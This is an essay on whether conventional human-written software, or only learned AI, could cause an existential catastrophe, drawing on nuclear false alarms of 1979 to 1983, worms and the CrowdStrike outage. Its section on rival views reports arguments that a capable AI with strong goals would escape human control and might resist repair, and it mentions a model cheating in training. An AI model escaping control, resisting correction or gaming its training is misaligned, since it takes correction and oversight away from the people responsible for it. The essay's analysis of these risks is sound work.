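# Can human-written software cause an AI catastrophe, or only learned systems?

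## What separates written software from learned systems, and what a catastrophe requires

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to recover from disaster or to direct its own future. Most people who now argue that artificial intelligence could cause one have in mind neural networks, which acquire their behaviour through automated training and are hard even for their makers to interpret. But people put computers in charge of dangerous machinery decades before neural networks worked well, and some older arguments about dangerous AI describe agents that a programmer would write by hand. It is therefore unclear whether the danger is peculiar to systems that learn or whether ordinary code could pose it too. If ordinary code could, then rules that a person wrote and can read would not be enough protection by themselves.

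### One spam filter, built in two ways

Conventional software is a program whose rules someone wrote as source code. For example, a programmer can write a junk email filter with a rule that moves a message to the junk folder if the subject line contains "you have won" and the sender is not in the address book. A few dozen rules like that make a usable filter, and each is there because somebody thought of it. When the filter throws out an invitation to a prize-giving, the programmer finds the line responsible and changes it.

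The other way starts from examples. People label several thousand messages as spam or not spam. The programmer gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, which starts at zero, and writes a formula instead of rules. The formula adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a score *s*, then turns the score into a probability of spam, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Training goes through the labelled messages and, after each one, changes the weight of every word in it by η(*y* − *p*), where *y* is 1 for spam and 0 for other mail, and η is a small step size. If the filter rated a spam message at 0.2, the weight of each word in it rises by 0.8η. If it rated the message at 0.99, the weights rise by only 0.01η. After enough passes, "prize" might have a weight of 2.1 and "invoice" a weight of −0.7. The programmer wrote the formula and the training loop, but nobody chose these weights. The result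 is a learned model, meaning that its behaviour depends on weights adjusted in training and no one wrote the rules it follows.

A neural network works the same way, but with many layers of such sums and vastly more weights. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, describes the usual training method, gradient descent, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). An algorithm called backpropagation calculates which direction to change all the weights to improve performance fastest on a chosen criterion, the training program changes them slightly in that direction, and the process repeats many times. A person can look up "prize" in the word-counting filter and see why a message went to the junk folder, but inspecting a large network reveals what *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software* describes as "billions upon billions of floating-point numbers, arranged in matrices", and nothing that resembles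 program code.

Weights do nothing alone, though. Conventional code has to fetch the mail, split it into words, compare the result with a threshold and move the message. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found the boundary between "model" and "system" very unclear. For present-day neural networks, they propose that a model is the trained parameters plus the architecture, and a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Here, a composite system means one or more learned models joined to conventional software, tools, memory, other models or people. The conventional code that feeds the model inputs, runs its actions and stores its memory is called a scaffold or harness.

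The distinction has already mattered in court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the components around the model had drawn out the behaviour. The same model with different components around it might not have produced such material.

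### What people mean by "black box"

Someone who calls a neural network a black box may mean that nobody wrote its rules, that nobody can look inside it, or that nobody can tell in advance what it will do. People probably treat one of these claims as implying another because none of them is true of simple programs like the hand-written spam rules, which a person wrote and people can read and predict. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) describes symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming with explicit facts and rules, as "fully predictable systems", on the grounds that such programs answer only within what people programmed them to do.

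Human authorship does not provide that. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker always answered correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite: D runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker answered, so the checker was wrong, and no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every question about what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One such question is whether a program ever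 prints the word *fire*.

Short code can be opaque in this way too. A program of five or six lines can check the even numbers from four upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone can read it in a minute, but knowing whether it ever stops requires settling Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, which mathematicians worked on for more than 250 years without finding a proof.

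These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program through formal verification (a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification), usually when its authors wrote the code with the proof in mind. The theorems apply to learned systems as well as written software, since a learned model inside a loop is also a program. In practice, search is a more common obstacle to predicting a program's behaviour. The author of a chess program knows every line of it but still cannot name its next move without running it, because that would require playing chess at the program's level.

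When written code misbehaves, people can usually explain why afterwards. If the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, reliably does something odd, its developers can generally say why, often within minutes. Steven Byrnes (2023) gives this example in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. He adds that some bugs do take person-years to understand, and that they make good stories partly because they are rare.

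Byrnes was answering an essay in which Quintin Pope and Belrose argued that neural networks, usually called black boxes, are white boxes, and that human brains are the black boxes. The essay put the risk of human extinction from future AI at about 1%. Belrose had already made the core argument in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Nobody can observe most of what goes on in a brain, so parents and teachers shape children from the outside, with role models, rewards and punishments, and even this works tolerably well. Developers can read and change everything inside a network with almost no effort, which makes gradient descent possible. Belrose claims that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick, because it takes all of the network's internal processing into account. If the AI were secretly planning to kill its user, training would almost surely make the plan less likely, because training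 favours the simplest solution that performs well and the plan does nothing to improve performance.

Byrnes proposes that everyone stop using both terms and accept two facts. The first is that developers can view every weight and activation of a language model and run gradient descent on it, which no one can do to a mouse or a person. The second is that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model reliably outputs "apple" rather than "banana" after some prompt. He thinks neither fact alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, agrees with the second point in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*. He says that having the weights is very far from understanding what goes on in them, and that research into reading networks moves slowly.

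Belrose is right that developers who have seen a model misbehave can change it directly, with a precision that no teacher has. But this access does not by itself make the model safe. Gradient descent improves performance on a criterion that somebody specified, over examples that somebody supplied, so it does not directly correct a bad disposition that doesn't hurt performance on those examples. Her reply has to rest on the claim that training favors simple solutions, which is an empirical claim that having the weights does not establish. A language model that learned to cheat in training is evidence on this point. Byrnes also doubts that the argument applies to AI trained in other ways. People can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains do not reliably overwrite it.

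For questions of catastrophe, it is useful to define a black box strictly, as a system whose behaviour nobody can explain or predict from its internals, even with full access to them. Today's large language models mostly fit this definition, but the word-counting filter does not, even though no human set its weights. A large enough body of human-written code could come close, and how close depends on the code.

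### Where European law draws the line

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 adds that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 without changing this definition.

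The same recital also counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques of AI. These draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded, and people write them by hand, so the recital does not simply separate written software from learned systems. In *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the two parts of the recital. They argue that a Java compiler does not count as AI, however complicated it is, and neither does a program that decides asylum cases by applying human-made rules. A logic-based program that first worked out *how* to decide such cases, and then decided them, would count, but they doubt that any such program exists, with the possible exception of expert systems (programs that reason from a large store of specialists' knowledge). They also observe that, on a loose reading, every program infers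 something from a symbolic representation of its task.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published in draft in February and in final form in July, are not legally binding. Under the guidelines, trained spam filters, expert systems and "search and optimisation methods" count as AI systems. The guidelines exclude databases and ordinary spreadsheets because they follow fixed rules that people programmed. They also exclude, as a classical heuristic, a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula. Some learned models are excluded too, such as those that only speed up an established physics simulation. One paragraph gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, while a later paragraph mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems".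 Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary by lawyers on the February draft, complained that the examples lacked an obvious underlying logic and magnified the contradictions of the recital.

A hand-written planner is a borderline case. It takes a goal, a description of the world and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. This makes it a simple kind of optimiser, meaning a system that searches among actions or plans for the one that scores highest on an objective. The recital's phrase about inferring from a "symbolic representation of the task to be solved" describes it well, and the European Commission lists search methods as AI. But the chess program also searches, and it is excluded. Hermanns and colleagues' reading would probably exclude most planners too. Probably a general-purpose planner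 counts as an AI system and a narrow game-player does not, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle that authoritatively.

Whether the EU AI Act counts a program as AI matters less for catastrophe than it seems to, because the classification does not change how much harm the program can do. Lawmakers drew the line by technique to protect rights and ensure product safety. Article 2(3) also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever technique they use.

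### Five conditions for an existential catastrophe

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a given kind of system could lead to a given harm. For an existential catastrophe, such an account has to make five things plausible together:

1. Somebody can build the system.
2. The system can reach harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, through its own abilities or through what people have connected to it.
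3. It acts wrongly, or it acts as intended for a hostile user.
4. Correction fails: people do not notice in time, or cannot stop it.
5. Recovery fails: the survivors, if there are any, can never regain what the disaster took.

Arguments about AI risk often overlook the last of these conditions. Suppose a fault in control software brings down power grids on several continents, operators cannot stop it, and the resulting famine kills a hundred million people. This would meet the first four conditions and be among the worst events in history, but it would not be existential if enough people, land, tools and knowledge remained for the survivors to rebuild and govern themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress this distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They argue that human populations live far apart and in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to show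 why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, and evidence for one step does not support the next. They add that recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technology.

They distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have no real influence over the long-term future and no realistic way to regain it. This doesn't require a disaster, because institutions could gradually hand decisions to machines until nobody could take them back.

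Because a route needs all five conditions, modest doubts about each make the whole route unlikely. If each condition has an even chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the route has about a 3% chance. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers on their chain, which is sensible because the links differ from one route to another and can depend on each other. A faulty program does nothing to prevent its own repair, but a capable planner with a bad objective might find that repair, and later recovery, would lower its score. The fourth and fifth conditions would then become more likely for the same reason as the third. People disagree more about how much weight to give that possibility than about anything else in the subject.

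### Three rival answers

The view that only learned systems are dangerous starts from how developers make them. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* opens its case by saying that modern AIs are "grown" by automated processes, whereas humans once designed and coded them. *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software* acknowledges that conventional programs are also full of bugs, any of which might crash the program or throw a value off by orders of magnitude, but says that engineers can review and patch them. Neither text claims that written software is safe. The view turns their contrast into a boundary and rules out hand-written programs on the grounds that they are too weak to do enough harm or that people can correct them.

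Others hold that any sufficiently capable optimiser is dangerous, whether it was written by hand or learned. Byrnes makes this argument without mentioning weights. Suppose someone builds an AI that strongly wants some outcome in the world and reasons about how to get it. If that desire outweighs its habits of obedience, and the AI is capable enough, it will permanently escape human control, because control gets in the way of most goals. He expects people to build such AIs even if a safe method is available, out of ambition, curiosity or misplaced faith in a guardrail. AIXI and the cauldron robot, two agents written entirely by hand, belong to this line of thought. Its weak point is the assumption that someone builds such an AI, since it may be impossible for anyone to write an optimiser that strong without using learning.

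The remaining answer is that the danger lies in whole systems. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that human misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure to deploy can each lead to catastrophe, and that focusing on a single rogue AI leaves out much of this. A fairly limited program becomes hard to control once people run it at large scale or connect it to important decisions. On this view, what a component is connected to and who can still interrupt it matter more than whether it was written or learned. This answer risks explaining too much, because almost any disaster involves a whole system of machines and people. The claim is informative only if someone can name the part, written or learned, without which the harm would not have happened.

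## Nuclear warning systems and the false alarms of 1979 to 1983

Conventional software could most directly cause a civilisational disaster through nuclear weapons, because people have already built the weapons and put computers into the process that leads to their use. A program with no goals or ability to plan could start a war by producing a false warning that commanders believe. Warning computers produced several false warnings during the Cold War, and declassified American documents show in some detail how two of them happened and who caught them.

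### How the American system worked

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, describes a system that checked every launch twice. Infrared satellites looked for the heat of a burning rocket motor, and then radars on the ground tracked the missile itself. Few faults or natural events could imitate both signals. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which analysed them and sent the results to three other command posts, including one in the Pentagon and one belonging to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts. NORAD's system, which followed rules written by people, had 84 computers and more than 10 million program instructions,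 according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

When something looked suspicious, duty officers held a conference call. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one. In 1979 the officers held 1,544 routine calls and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms between January 1979 and June 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. Everyone had to work quickly because a missile from the Soviet Union would land in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine could land sooner.

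### The test attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom 1979), a White House cover note, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Jimmy Carter. Brown said NORAD's staff could not immediately tell the display from a real attack, so they began the alert procedures. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches. The radars had detected no missiles either. The officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

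By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that staff were testing software on NORAD's computers and the simulated attack somehow crossed into the live display. It corrects the popular story, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that staff would not have to test software on the live system again.

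Accounts disagree about how far the alarm went. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces raised their alert level. According to a headline in a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes. Brown's account of the nuclear forces is probably the more reliable one. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the event, and had access to the people involved.

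Sources disagree about the date of the best-known story about these alarms. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the 3 a.m. call better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

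### The faulty chip of June 1980

To check its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages failed, and some of the zeros became 2s, so a count of 000 could turn into 002 or 200. The errors were random, so different command posts received different numbers.

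SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles, then more 18 seconds later. SAC phoned NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles, but SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon received a warning of submarine missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and the posts' screens showed different things. Even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because its crew was still following the conference procedure.

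On 6 June, engineers recreated the computer configuration of 3 June to find the fault. This reproduced the false warning, and the bomber crews started their engines again. A military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, also mentions a smaller version of the same failure on 28 May.

GAO blamed the software as well as the chip, because the software did not properly check outgoing warnings. No program compared NORAD's outgoing messages with the data used to produce them, and NORAD's staff had no display of what the other posts were receiving. Programmers added such a comparison and a cyclic redundancy check, a short code calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect corruption. NORAD also stopped using the attack format for line tests. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, which gave him little more discretion than a program.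 SAC changed those orders so that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data.

The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because starting the engines was a precaution and an attack would have required many further decisions. That seems right for June 1980. But according to the National Security Archive, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same fault could have been much more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. On 15 March, less than three months before the June alarm, the Soviet Union had launched four submarine missiles in an exercise, and the calculated path of one seemed to lead to the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the officers could not have dismissed the alarm because the sensors showed nothing.

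The precautions could also have alarmed the Soviets. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and respond to it, setting off a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones. In 1985, GAO told Congress that false events were still occurring at NORAD.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

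Soviet records of the 1983 alarm are much thinner, and most of the story comes from interviews that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, gave many years later. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, computers in a bunker near Moscow indicated that one American missile was on its way, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had reached the satellites at an unusual angle, and the system had classified it as missile launches. The program's designers had not allowed for this situation, and apparently no part had broken. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, the computer put the probability of an attack at 100%.

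The Sun Journal describes 80 technicians and 40 officers jumping up and looking towards Petrov's post. He decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, and attributed the decision to a funny feeling in his gut. Physics Today gives his reasons: an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. The radars could not have helped much at first, because they cannot detect missiles below the horizon and would have picked up real ones only minutes later.

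Petrov's judgement mattered, but it may not have been the only safeguard against war. According to Peace Magazine, the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Accounts differ on whether he then phoned his superiors to report a malfunction or kept the warning to himself. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) argues that early warning played a fairly small role in Soviet nuclear operations. The system never covered all possible launch areas. Its main purpose was to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, and the five missiles it reported did not look like such an attack.

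Petrov's superiors, however, were unusually inclined to expect an attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in 1983 Soviet leaders and intelligence officers feared, to varying degrees, that the West would strike first. Three weeks before the alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner. If Petrov had confirmed the warning, a Soviet launch would have been more likely, though nobody knows by how much.

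### What Perimeter automated

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, partly because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, the system could let a small crew in a deep bunker launch special rockets without a new order. In flight, the rockets would transmit launch commands to missiles in their silos. The system checked the conditions and passed on the commands largely automatically, but in this account people still made the final decision.

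The National Security Archive's 2012 account describes Perimeter as semi-automatic, but Western writers often call it a "dead hand" or doomsday machine, which suggests that it could fire without human involvement. The account also says that Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that so few people and so much automation controlled a launch. Russia has not released the records, so it is uncertain how much freedom the crew had to refuse. The system's current state is also unclear, although the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty.

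Perimeter may also have made war by mistake less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, argued that leaders who could count on retaliation after their deaths would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. A false alarm from the satellites could not have activated the system alone, because it also had to detect nuclear explosions. The danger would have come from an accidental explosion or a limited attack that also cut communications, because the crew would then have had to decide with very little information.

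### How much the human checks matter

The risk of an accidental launch depends heavily on how reliably people catch errors. If there are 0.6 serious false alarms a year for 40 years, or 24 in total, and each has the same independent chance *q* of leading to a launch, the chance of at least one launch is 1 − (1 − *q*)^24. That is about 2.4% if *q* is 0.1%, and about 92% if *q* is 10%.

Suppose the duty officers, the senior commanders and the political leader can each stop a false alarm, and each catches 90% of the false alarms that reach them. One false alarm in a thousand then gets past all three, and removing one of the three makes *q* ten times larger.

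| Human checks left | Chance that one alarm leads to launch | Chance of a launch over 40 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Two | 1% | 21% |
| One | 10% | 92% |
| None | 100% | Practically certain |

With no checks at all, the first serious false alarm would start a war, after about 20 months on average.

All of these inputs are assumptions, and the number of alarms depends on what counts as serious. There were four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980. At that rate, there would be about 107 alarms over 40 years, and a 0.1% chance of accidental launch per alarm would give a total of about 10%. There has been no accidental launch so far, which is some evidence against the highest values of *q*, since a 10% chance per alarm would leave only an 8% chance of getting through 24 alarms. But it does little to show whether *q* is 0.1% or 1%.

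The weakest assumption is probably that the checks fail independently. In a crisis, officers and leaders would all be more inclined to believe a warning, so their checks would weaken together. If 23 alarms each had a 0.1% chance of getting past all three checks, and one alarm during a crisis had a 20% chance, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 22%. Permanently removing one of the three checks would have roughly the same effect.

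Software could also do some of this checking. A rule that ignored NORAD's warnings unless the sensors confirmed them would have caught the errors of 1979 and 1980, and a rule that ignored warnings of very small attacks would have caught the error of 1983. But programmers would have had to think of these rules in advance, whereas the officers worked out what was wrong during the alarms, from evidence that nobody had programmed the computers to compare.

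In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Neither pledge is a treaty, and Russia joined neither. A nonbinding UN General Assembly resolution in late 2025 also called for human control. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, but all three false alarms began in the information that such a decision would be based on. Under it, a president could keep full control of the launch order and still have only five minutes to judge a warning that no person had checked.

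### Whether a nuclear war would be existential

An accidental launch could start a war that kills billions of people. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine could kill more than five billion people after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after a war between India and Pakistan. In their worst case, burning cities put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight for years and causes harvests to collapse. Yuning Shi and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a war on this scale could cut world maize production by about 80%, although crop varieties suited to shorter, cooler seasons would recover some of the loss.

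Researchers disagree about the amount of soot. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a limited war between India and Pakistan in 2018 and found that little soot would rise high enough to cause a long winter. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and other researchers replied that the Los Alamos group had simulated a fire in an area with too little fuel. If the Los Alamos finding also holds for larger wars, the famine would be much smaller, though the bombs themselves could still kill hundreds of millions.

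Even Xia's worst case leaves billions of people alive after two years. In 1983 scientists including Paul Ehrlich and Carl Sagan wrote that they could not exclude human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the next century, partly because people in places such as New Zealand would probably survive. No society has ever had to rebuild after most of the world's people died, but the survivors would have land, tools and books, and the sky would clear within a decade or so. An accidental nuclear war would therefore meet the first four conditions for an existential catastrophe but probably not the fifth. If the chance of a launch were 2.4%, and we also assume that one launch in a hundred would lead to a collapse without recovery, the existential risk would be about 1 in 4,000.

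### Nuclear risk or AI risk

One could reasonably object that these cases are examples of nuclear risk rather than AI risk, because physicists and governments created the danger. Without the warheads, the chip failure of June 1980 would only have put a wrong number on a screen. The warning programs had no goals, did not resist correction and could not have harmed anyone by themselves. A false warning can also happen without a computer fault, as the misleading missile test of March 1980 shows.

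But the software also helped create launch on warning, the policy that made its errors dangerous. A country can launch on warning only if it can detect an attack, assess it and tell its leaders within minutes, and Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States could not do this without computers. Without such a system, a government would have to wait for the first explosions before retaliating, so a false alarm could not set off a retaliation.

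The objection also cannot depend on who built the weapons. If a learned AI deliberately tricked a government into launching its missiles, most people would call that an AI catastrophe, even though the weapons already existed. But unlike the NORAD program, such an AI would choose the weapons as a means to an end and could look for another way to achieve its goal if someone disconnected it from them. Human-written software can therefore cause a nuclear catastrophe without being a dangerous AI, and people can remove its part in that risk by refusing to launch on a warning alone.

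## Worms, faulty updates and self-replicating machines

The nuclear warning programs were dangerous only because people had connected them to weapons. A program can also do great damage by running on many computers at once, whether it copies itself from one to the next or a company installs it on all of them. Fixed code written by people has done this several times, and the world recovered each time.

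### The Morris worm of 1988

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run independently and send working copies of itself to other machines. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one onto the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. At the time, the internet connected about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and research centres. The worm destroyed no files, but it kept reinfecting the same machines until the extra copies overloaded them.

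A group at Berkeley published interim steps to halt the worm less than 12 hours after its discovery, and patches for all the flaws it used followed that night. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which slowed the spread of the instructions. Even so, GAO (1989) found that most sites had removed the worm within two days.

Press accounts said the worm had infected 6,000 computers, but this number was poorly supported. It came from applying MIT's estimate that 10% of its own machines were infected to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought the number was between 1,000 and 3,000, and estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm could infect only two types of computer. Experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased files or gone unnoticed for weeks, so its mildness was partly its author's choice.

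### NotPetya in 2017

NotPetya destroyed data. It demanded a ransom for unlocking each computer, but its creators had kept no record of the keys. Russian military intelligence released it on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices, according to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020). Britain and the United States also blamed Russia, which denied it and pointed out that the program had infected Russian computers too (Fortune, 2018). NotPetya first spread through Ukrainian tax software, then passed from Ukrainian subsidiaries into the networks of multinational companies.

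The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its chairman said this would normally take at least six months, according to CIO Dive, but the staff finished in ten days. Meanwhile, they ran the business largely by hand, and cargo volume fell by only 20%. Maersk had no backups of its domain controllers, the servers that check who may log in to the network. Luckily, a single intact one turned up in a remote office in Ghana, where a power cut had knocked it offline just before the attack, according to The Cipher Brief.

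The eight listed companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied reported a total of about $1.8 billion in costs. Their customers lost roughly another $7.3 billion because they could not get deliveries, medicines or services on time. Customers who could turn to other suppliers lost less, and the researchers found no significant losses among the customers' own customers.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

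CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company sent out new rules for detecting attacks, and computers that loaded them crashed. It withdrew the rules 78 minutes later. By then they had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

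CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one of the new rules, which checked 21 inputs although the program supplied only 20. The program therefore tried to read a 21st from memory beyond the end of the list. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it, and neither the tests nor several previous updates exposed the mistake. CrowdStrike also did not release such rules in stages, so the fault could not show up in a small group of customers before everyone else received it. The company's product includes learned models, but according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the faulty rules were separate from them.

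By 29 July, about 99% of the type of installation affected by the CrowdStrike outage was back online, which is within the normal weekly variation. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The outage also disrupted digital services at at least 759 American hospitals. More than a fifth of the disruptions that researchers observed involved services for patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*.

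### Why fixed code stops spreading

Worms spread much as infections do, and a simple model of infection describes both:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Here *I* is the number of infected machines, and d*I*/d*t* is how fast that number changes. *N* is the number of machines the worm can infect. β is the number of new infections one infected machine would cause per hour if all the others were clean, and γ is the fraction of infected machines that people clean each hour. 1 − *I*/*N* is the share of these *N* machines that are uninfected, so the worm spreads more slowly as fewer targets remain. In this version of the model, the worm can reinfect a machine that someone has cleaned but not patched.

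While most targets are still clean, each infected machine infects β/γ others before someone cleans it. If this ratio is above 1, the worm spreads until it levels off at *N*(1 − γ/β) machines. If it is below 1, the worm dies out.

Suppose a worm can infect 100,000 machines, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, so β/γ is 8. Starting from ten infected machines, the worm reaches about 9,700 in ten hours and would eventually level off at 87,500. At the ten-hour mark, administrators patch 90% of all the machines, including 90% of the infected ones, which they also clean. *N* falls to 10,000. Nine out of ten infection attempts now reach a patched machine, so β falls to 0.08 and β/γ to 0.8. In the next hour, the 970 machines still infected cause about 70 new infections, while people clean 97 machines. The worm is now dying out, although nobody has found every copy and 10% of the machines are still unpatched. In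 this example, patching any share above 87.5% would have been enough to make the worm die out.

A fixed worm cannot adapt when defenders patch the flaws it uses. Its author chose those flaws before releasing it, so a patch that stops one copy stops them all. The worm also cannot correct mistakes in its own code. In the first version of Code Red, a worm from July 2001, every copy worked through the same list of addresses, so new copies kept trying machines that earlier copies had already tried. This version spread slowly until someone released a corrected one.

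The model makes patching look easier than it is. Microsoft had fixed the main flaw NotPetya exploited before the attack, but the program could also spread to patched machines in another way, so not every patched machine was protected. Patching also comes too late if a worm stays hidden until it has infected nearly everything. The model does not apply to CrowdStrike's update, because every machine received it from one source rather than from another machine. In the last two cases, *N* and people's ability to manage without the machines matter more than the speed of patching.

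### Varied systems, offline backups and manual work

No worm or update has reached every computer, because computers differ. CrowdStrike's update did not affect Mac or Linux machines. NotPetya cost the advertising company WPP only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated, while the drug company Merck lost about $670 million. Backups kept off the network also limit the damage, because a program cannot erase what it cannot reach. People can also do some work without computers. During the CrowdStrike outage, the hospital group Mass General Brigham had its clinicians record patient information on paper, according to Healthcare Brew.

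These protections might be weaker in a much larger disaster. Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days while most other companies, engineers and equipment suppliers were working normally. If a worm wiped every Windows computer on the same day, everyone would need the same help at once, and hospitals, payments and food deliveries could fail together. Manual work also gets harder as staff who remember the old procedures retire. Six weeks after NotPetya, a European delivery business owned by FedEx was still running some operations by hand, and its customers still faced delays.

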